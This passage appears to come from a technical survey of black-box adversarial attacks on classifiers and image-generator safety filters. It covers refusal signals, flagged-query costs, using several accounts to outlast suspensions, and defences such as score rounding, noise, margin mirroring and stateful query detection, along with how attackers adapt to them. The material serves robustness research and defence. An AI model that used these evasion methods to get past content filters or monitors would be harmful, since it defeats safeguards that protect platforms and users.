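A refusal by the image filter shows that the prompt passed the first filter but the generated image didn't pass the second, so it gives the attacker indirect evidence about a picture they can't see. Whether the filter refuses also depends on the seed. If it withholds 30% of the images from a prompt, that prompt can produce an image on one query and a refusal on the next. The share of refusals is a graded signal, like the share of "does not match" verdicts in the earlier example, but estimating it takes many queries. With 20 images and a true share of 30%, the standard error is about ten percentage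 points.

A refusal with no explanation could come from the prompt filter or the image filter. If the same prompt later produces an image, the image filter is the more likely cause, assuming the prompt filter always gives the same answer. A service that reports which filter blocked the request saves the user those extra queries. This helps developers debug harmless requests, which is OpenAI's stated purpose for the added detail, but it also gives an attacker more information per reply.

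Zhang and colleagues distinguish external safeguards, which detect or correct a malicious prompt before it reaches the generator, from internal ones, which change the generator to steer its images away from malicious content. When a safeguard corrects the prompt or changes the generator, the user still gets an image instead of a refusal. A low CLIP score for that image could mean either that the generator failed to follow the prompt or that a safeguard worked as intended.

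Attackers with only this kind of access have evaded content filters, according to the same survey.

### Why refused queries cost more

The query budgets in the earlier comparisons treat every query alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that filter bad content, because a refusal can lead to throttling, suspension or the loss of an account. They call a query *flagged* if the target classifies it as bad, whatever it really shows. A photograph of a puppy that the filter wrongly rejects is flagged, while a harmful image that gets through is not. The attacker's cost is

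cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

One study counted flagged queries for five existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating each image's correct class as the one a filter would reject. For each attack, at least half the queries were flagged. HopSkipJump used a median of 1,752 queries to reach a set size of change to the image, of which 953 were flagged. For Brendel and colleagues' Boundary attack, 84% of queries were flagged. RayS, which limits the largest change to any pixel value, used 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

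These shares follow from how the attacks search. An efficient attack sends many queries near the decision boundary, where labels are most informative, and about half of those queries are flagged. Binary search has the same property.

The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. In the toy classifier, let "positive" be the flagged label. The binary search in the earlier example used six queries, three of them flagged, to place the boundary between b = 1.625 and b = 1.6875. Starting at b = 2, on the "negative" side, and moving back in steps of 0.0625 finds the same interval with seven queries, only one of them flagged.

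The two methods usually differ much more in total queries than in flagged queries. Binary search locates a boundary to one part in 1,000 in about ten queries, roughly five of them flagged. Going step by step takes up to 1,000 queries, one of them flagged. In that worst case, the slower method is better only if c_flagged is more than about 250 times c₀.

### A worked cost comparison

Debenedetti and colleagues modified several attacks so that fewer queries are flagged, though the attacks need more queries in total. They tested one of them, based on RayS, on the commercial detector with 200 images. To reach a median change of 32 out of 255 brightness levels, the original attack used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The modified attack used 311, of which 79 were flagged. They report that total queries increased by a factor of 1.21, but 311/225 is 1.38. Changes of this size are visible,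 although the images kept their original content.

With c₀ = 1, the total costs are:

| Extra cost of a flagged query | Original attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 311 |
| 1 | 397 | 390 |
| 10 | 1,945 | 1,101 |
| 1,000 | 172,225 | 79,311 |

The modified attack makes 86 more total queries but 93 fewer flagged ones, so it is cheaper once c_flagged exceeds about 0.92. When c_flagged is high, the query total hardly matters, and the original attack's cost approaches 172/79, or about 2.2, times that of the modified attack.

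The two attacks can also be compared by the number of accounts they use up. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's rules did in 2023, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12. This assumes that the attacker replaces each account at its first restriction.

A flagged query hurts an attacker more than an unflagged one, but how much more is uncertain in practice. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from the published rules of two social networks. One network allowed 2,400 posts a day, and they guessed that it would suspend an account after five to ten violations. That gives a ratio of only 240 to 480 for one day, so their higher estimate depends on spreading the attack over several days or on looser limits for ordinary posts.

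The ratio of c_flagged to c₀ matters most for attacks that limit the overall size of a change instead of the largest change to any pixel value. On ImageNet, the modified HopSkipJump attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,400 times as many accepted ones. Based on the original counts, it avoided about 340 flagged queries by making roughly 1.1 million additional queries. This is worth doing only if c_flagged is more than about 3,300 times c₀, which is within the estimated range but far from certain. One modified version of the RayS attack reduced both kinds of query by stopping distance measurements early once it had found a clear improvement.

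### Whether score-based results overstate the danger

A company testing its own filter has the scores, and a successful score-based attack shows that the filter has a weakness, even if an outsider could not have found it. Score-based results could still overstate how easily an outsider would find the weakness. But when Guo and colleagues gave score-based and hard-label attacks equal budgets, the hard-label attacks succeeded more often, partly because they had looser limits on edits.

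Counting flagged queries can also change how much access to scores helps an attacker. If "positive" is the flagged label in the toy runs, five of the score-based attack's six queries were flagged, as were five of the hard-label attack's seven. With c₀ = 1 for every query and c_flagged = 100 more for each flagged one, the totals are 506 and 507, so saving one accepted query makes almost no difference.

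Larger score-based attacks could be hard to carry out for the same reason. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that existing ones usually start from the original input and improve it step by step, so nearly all their queries are flagged until they succeed. On a platform that acted after seven refusals, TextFooler would usually reach the limit while still ranking the words of a 20-word text. An attacker with access to scores doesn't have to search this way, but avoiding refusals means giving up some of the queries that TextFooler relies on.

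A transfer attack can avoid refusals during its search, but it succeeds less reliably. If the attacker trains the surrogate model on the target's labels, collecting enough examples of the rejected class will also trigger refusals.

Services that return scores often penalise flagged inputs less than services that return only a decision. The commercial detector returned a five-level score, expected customers to submit sexual images and charged the same for every query, so flagged inputs carried no penalty. Someone posting on a social network may get only a decision and may lose their account if their posts are flagged. Studies that use the social network case to justify hard-label access, but count only total queries, are using a measure that suits the commercial detector. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can weigh them for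 the service they have in mind. Their own count leaves out systems that look for suspicious patterns across queries, which could penalise an attacker even when the filter accepts every input.

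## Whether hiding scores protects a system

Hiding confidence scores makes a system safer only to the extent that hard-label attacks, which don't need the scores, do worse than score-based ones. The usual argument for hiding scores is that TextFooler and similar attacks need them to choose their next change, so withholding or distorting them should take away that guidance. But some distortions leave much of the guidance in place, and an attacker who loses the scores can switch to a hard-label attack.

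### Rounding

Suppose the toy classifier reports its probability to one decimal place. "A warm and funny film" then scores 0.9. Deleting "funny" gives 0.6, deleting "warm" gives 0.7 and deleting "film" still gives 0.9. TextFooler would rank the words in the same order as before and succeed in the same six queries. Rounding hinders ZOO more, because its tiny pixel changes move the score by far less than 0.1. Swapping a word often changes the score enough to show after rounding.

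Rounding is more effective if the classifier is overconfident. Suppose the provider multiplies z by ten, which leaves every label unchanged, and reports three decimals. The original now scores 1.000. Replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers the probability only to 0.9997, which also rounds to 1.000, so TextFooler discards the swap. No other single swap changes the reported score either, and the attack fails. But the classifier still labels "a mild and comical film" negative, so this adversarial text still works if an attacker finds it another way.

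In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made real text classifiers overconfident in this way by dividing the model's raw class scores, its *logits*, by a small number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A large temperature makes the model underconfident instead. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on MR, a dataset of short film reviews. The DeepWordBug attack changes characters.

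| Model | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| Overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 37.7% |
| Underconfident | 89.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% | 31.2% |
| Retrained on DeepWordBug's texts | 87.1% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% | 34.7% |

Overconfidence tripled the model's accuracy under TextFooler without changing any of its predictions. The paper calls this an "illusion of robustness" because most of the gain disappears once the attacker rescales the scores. With two classes, the temperature can't change which of two texts has the higher score before rounding, so the attacks presumably failed because the computer rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1.

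Some forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, cause the same overconfidence by accident. A model trained with one of them had an average confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy of 56.5% under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend that testers adjust the temperature before they conclude that a model is robust.

### Random noise

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) add new random noise to the hidden layers of a text classifier each time it processes a text. They prove that, for small noise, the importance TextFooler would measure for a word becomes a random number centred on the true value. With enough noise, the attacker starts replacing the wrong words. The method needs no retraining and no list of the synonyms an attacker might use. They report robustness close to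 that of the best existing defences on two datasets.

An attacker can average the noise away by querying each text more than once, and can choose how many extra queries to make. If the toy classifier's scores had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, TextFooler would wrongly rank "warm" above "funny" about 6% of the time with one query per text, and about 0.1% of the time with four.

Unlike rounding, noise inside the model can also change labels. "A mild and comical film", with a true score of 0.475, would be labeled "positive" about 31% of the time. This should hinder hard-label attacks, which rely on labels near the decision boundary. It also gives honest users inconsistent answers, so Hoang and colleagues keep the noise small.

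### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, leave the model alone and alter its scores after it has made its prediction. Their defence, AAA, works on the *margin*, the top class's logit minus the runner-up's. A score-based attack keeps a change that lowers the margin and succeeds when the original class loses its lead. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reports a mirror image within each:

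reported margin = c − α(m − c), where c = (⌊m/τ⌋ + ½) · τ

Here m is the true margin, c is the middle of its interval, ⌊·⌋ rounds down and α is 1. A margin of 5 becomes 1 and a margin of 1 becomes 5, so small steps towards the boundary look like steps away from it.

For the toy classifier, the margin is the absolute value of z. Mirroring alone gives:

| Text | True margin | Reported margin | True p(positive) | Reported p(positive) | Label |
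|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a warm and funny film" | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.881 | 0.982 | positive |
| "a mild and funny film" | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.750 | 0.993 | positive |
| "a warm and comical film" | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.690 | 0.995 | positive |
| "a mild and comical film" | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.475 | 0.003 | negative |

TextFooler would reject both single swaps, since each seems to make the classifier more confident. The labels stay correct because a margin between 0 and 6 stays in that range.

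AAA also tries to keep the reported confidence accurate. It searches for logits that minimise

|margin − mirrored margin| + β · |confidence − calibrated confidence|

with β = 5. The calibrated confidence comes from a temperature that the defender tunes on separate data. With many classes, the defence has some room to satisfy both terms, since the lower-ranked classes affect the confidence but not the margin. A two-class model has no such room, because the margin fixes the confidence. The tests below used ten or 1,000 classes, so they don't show that AAA would keep a sentiment classifier calibrated.

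Chen and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. The table shows calibration error, where lower is better, and accuracy after up to 2,500 queries by Square attack, a score-based method that changes random square patches.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: attacked | Calibration error | ImageNet: no attack | ImageNet: attacked | Calibration error |
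|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 77.1% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Noise added to the image | 91.1% | 49.2% | 6.3% | 75.3% | 50.5% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 66.3% | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| AAA | 94.8% | 80.6% | 2.5% | 77.2% | 62.5% | 4.3% |

These attackers trusted the scores. An attacker who knew about the mirroring could instead keep the changes that raise the reported margin, which would restore the six-query attack in the toy example. On CIFAR-10, this reversal lowered accuracy after 100 queries from 81.4% to 57.3%. With a smoother version of the defence, based on a sine curve, accuracy was 76.4%.

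*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes a simple way around the sine version too. The attacker switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever progress stalls, which reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. In the paper's own defence, the reported margin jumps between a rising and a falling line in narrow bands, so neither direction is reliable for long. Against the most damaging of four attack tactics, three models kept between 60.9% and 81.4% accuracy with this defence, compared with 36.8% to 56.3% with the sine version.

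The tactic that worked best against the new defence sometimes accepts a worse score by design. It is a weak attack even on an undefended model, which kept 58.1% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the same model with the defence. A better tactic could lower the defended model's accuracy further.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the standard attack's chance of success against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. If no step changes the margin by more than ε, the limit is p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, where p is the probability of the rising line. With p = ½, τ = 6 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2⁻⁵⁹. With the same p and τ, it rises to 25% if one step can move the margin by 2. The guarantee is likely to be much weaker for text than for images, because swapping a single word can have a large effect.

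### What the labels still allow

Neither of these defences changes the labels. Chen and colleagues state that AAA doesn't apply to hard-label attacks, and Fu and colleagues say that their defence "neither helps nor harms" against them. The hard-label attack on the toy text takes seven queries with or without AAA. A model with either defence is therefore as vulnerable to hard-label attacks as it would be without it, however well the altered scores mislead an attacker who reads them.

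Chen and colleagues consider this a minor gap, because hard-label attacks on images usually need thousands of queries. Their appendix supports this for small changes but not for large ones. It compares Square attack with RamBoAttack, a hard-label method, on the same CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 queries each. The first column gives the limit on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

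| Limit on change | Score-based, no defence | Score-based, AAA | Hard-label, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| 1.0 | 2.2% | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 63.5% | 10.4% |

The last column also shows how much the provider would gain against these two attacks by returning only labels. With a limit of 1.5, accuracy under attack would rise from almost zero to 94.1%, which strongly supports hiding scores. With a limit of 2.5, it would rise only to 10.4%. The 63.5% for AAA in that row is misleading, because an attacker who ignored the altered scores should be able to reduce accuracy to about 10%.

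For text, the result depends just as much on the edit limit. With no limit, random synonyms fool BERT on most short reviews within 50 queries, so hiding the scores can't help much. Hiding them could help more when edits are limited to around 10% of the words, because the hard-label genetic attack then fails on most such reviews even with 100 queries. Even then, an attacker may be able to build a graded signal from labels or prompt a language model for a confidence score.

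### What honest users lose

Suppose a website sends every text with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human reviewer. The toy classifier's true score of 0.475 for "a mild and comical film" would trigger a review, as would a score rounded to 0.5. With only a label, the website couldn't tell that the text was borderline. The mirrored score of 0.003 is worse, because it makes a borderline text look certain. Rounding preserves the most information for honest users, but in the toy run it did nothing to stop the attacker.

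AAA's lower calibration error doesn't show that users can rely on its scores. Calibration error averages over groups of inputs, so a defence can lower it while reversing the confidence ranking of inputs within a group. A team that reviews its least certain cases first depends on that ranking. AAA also raised accuracy under attacks that followed the correct class's probability instead of the margin, from 71.2% to 82.6% on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The probabilities must therefore mislead attackers to some extent, and they would also mislead a user who compared similar inputs.

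The defence by Fu and colleagues can shift the margin by up to τ, which they set to 6. In a two-class model, that could change the reported odds by a factor of about 400.

### Detection across queries

A provider can also leave the replies unchanged and watch for attacks. Score-based and hard-label attackers both send many slightly different versions of one input, which an ordinary user of an image classifier has little reason to do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a stateful detector, meaning one that keeps a record of earlier queries. A neural network trained to turn similar images into similar vectors converts each query into a vector. The detector stores these vectors and raises an alarm when a new one is too close to its k nearest neighbours.

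This detector clears its memory after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm in every k + 1 queries, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out. If a text version used k = 50, TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review would cause at most 22 alarms. An attacker with 23 accounts could finish even after losing one account to each alarm.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises the earlier detector for this weakness and for the amount of computation needed to compare vectors. It hashes each image into a compact fingerprint that takes little space to store and little computation to compare, so the detector can keep checking after an alarm. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such defences have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

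A text's fingerprint could be the set of its neighbouring word pairs. "A warm and funny film" and "a warm and comical film" share two of their four pairs. Two versions of a 200-word review that differ in one word in the middle share 197 of 199 pairs, so a greedy attack on a long text would be easy to spot.

Attackers have adapted to detectors that flag a query for closely matching an earlier one, making those detectors less effective. Newer work therefore looks for more than a single close match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also argues against comparing queries only in pairs, because honest queries can be unexpectedly similar and cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also tracks how scores change over time, since the results of an attacker's successive queries are correlated. A provider could track these scores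 internally while showing users only labels.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector flagged every query from an attacker but also 6% of honest queries. If one query in 10,000 came from an attacker, the detector would raise about 600 false alarms for each true one. A service could slow down a flagged user's queries on that evidence, but it couldn't reasonably close the account.

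### Prompts that are supposed to be similar

False alarms would be a bigger problem for an image generator, because honest users also revise their prompts. They may change one adjective, fix a typo or request the same prompt again with a new seed. The attack by Gao and colleagues tried only around 20 wordings per prompt, and a persistent designer might try as many. The attack also generated a batch of images for each wording, which would look more unusual, but a service that sells images in bulk can't treat volume alone as evidence of an attack.

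The direction of the changes might distinguish an attacker from an honest user. An attacker's pictures drift away from the original prompt, while an honest user's should get closer to what the user wants. But the service doesn't know what the user wants, and a user who changes the wording may also have changed their mind. Such a detector would also miss the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which sends the generator only the finished prompt.

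Text-to-image services can't hide scores from an attacker, because they have to return the image and the attacker can compute a CLIP score from it.

### Changing the model instead

Adversarial training is meant to move the decision boundary, so it can help against attackers with any kind of access. Maheshwary and colleagues used their hard-label attack to make adversarial examples from 10% of the training texts in IMDB and SNLI. They added these to the training data, retrained BERT and attacked it again. They report that after-attack accuracy rose by 15% and the perturbation rate by 10%.

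The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points. They probably are, because a relative rise of 15% would raise IMDB accuracy only from 1.1% to 1.3%. A rise of 15 points would take it to about 16%, so the attack would still fool the retrained model on most reviews, though it would have to change more words.

The test also used the same attack that had produced the training examples, which can make a large difference. In the last row of the DeBERTa table, training on DeepWordBug's altered texts raised accuracy under DeepWordBug by 17 points, but under TextFooler by less than five. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by almost two points. On images, the drop was larger, at about eight points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet.

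Raina and colleagues report that training at a higher temperature improves genuine robustness to attacks the model hasn't seen, both alone and combined with adversarial training. There is less research on image generators. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that most work on their robustness dealt with prompts that name several objects or attributes, and described robustness to small text errors, such as typos and stray characters, as "underexplored".
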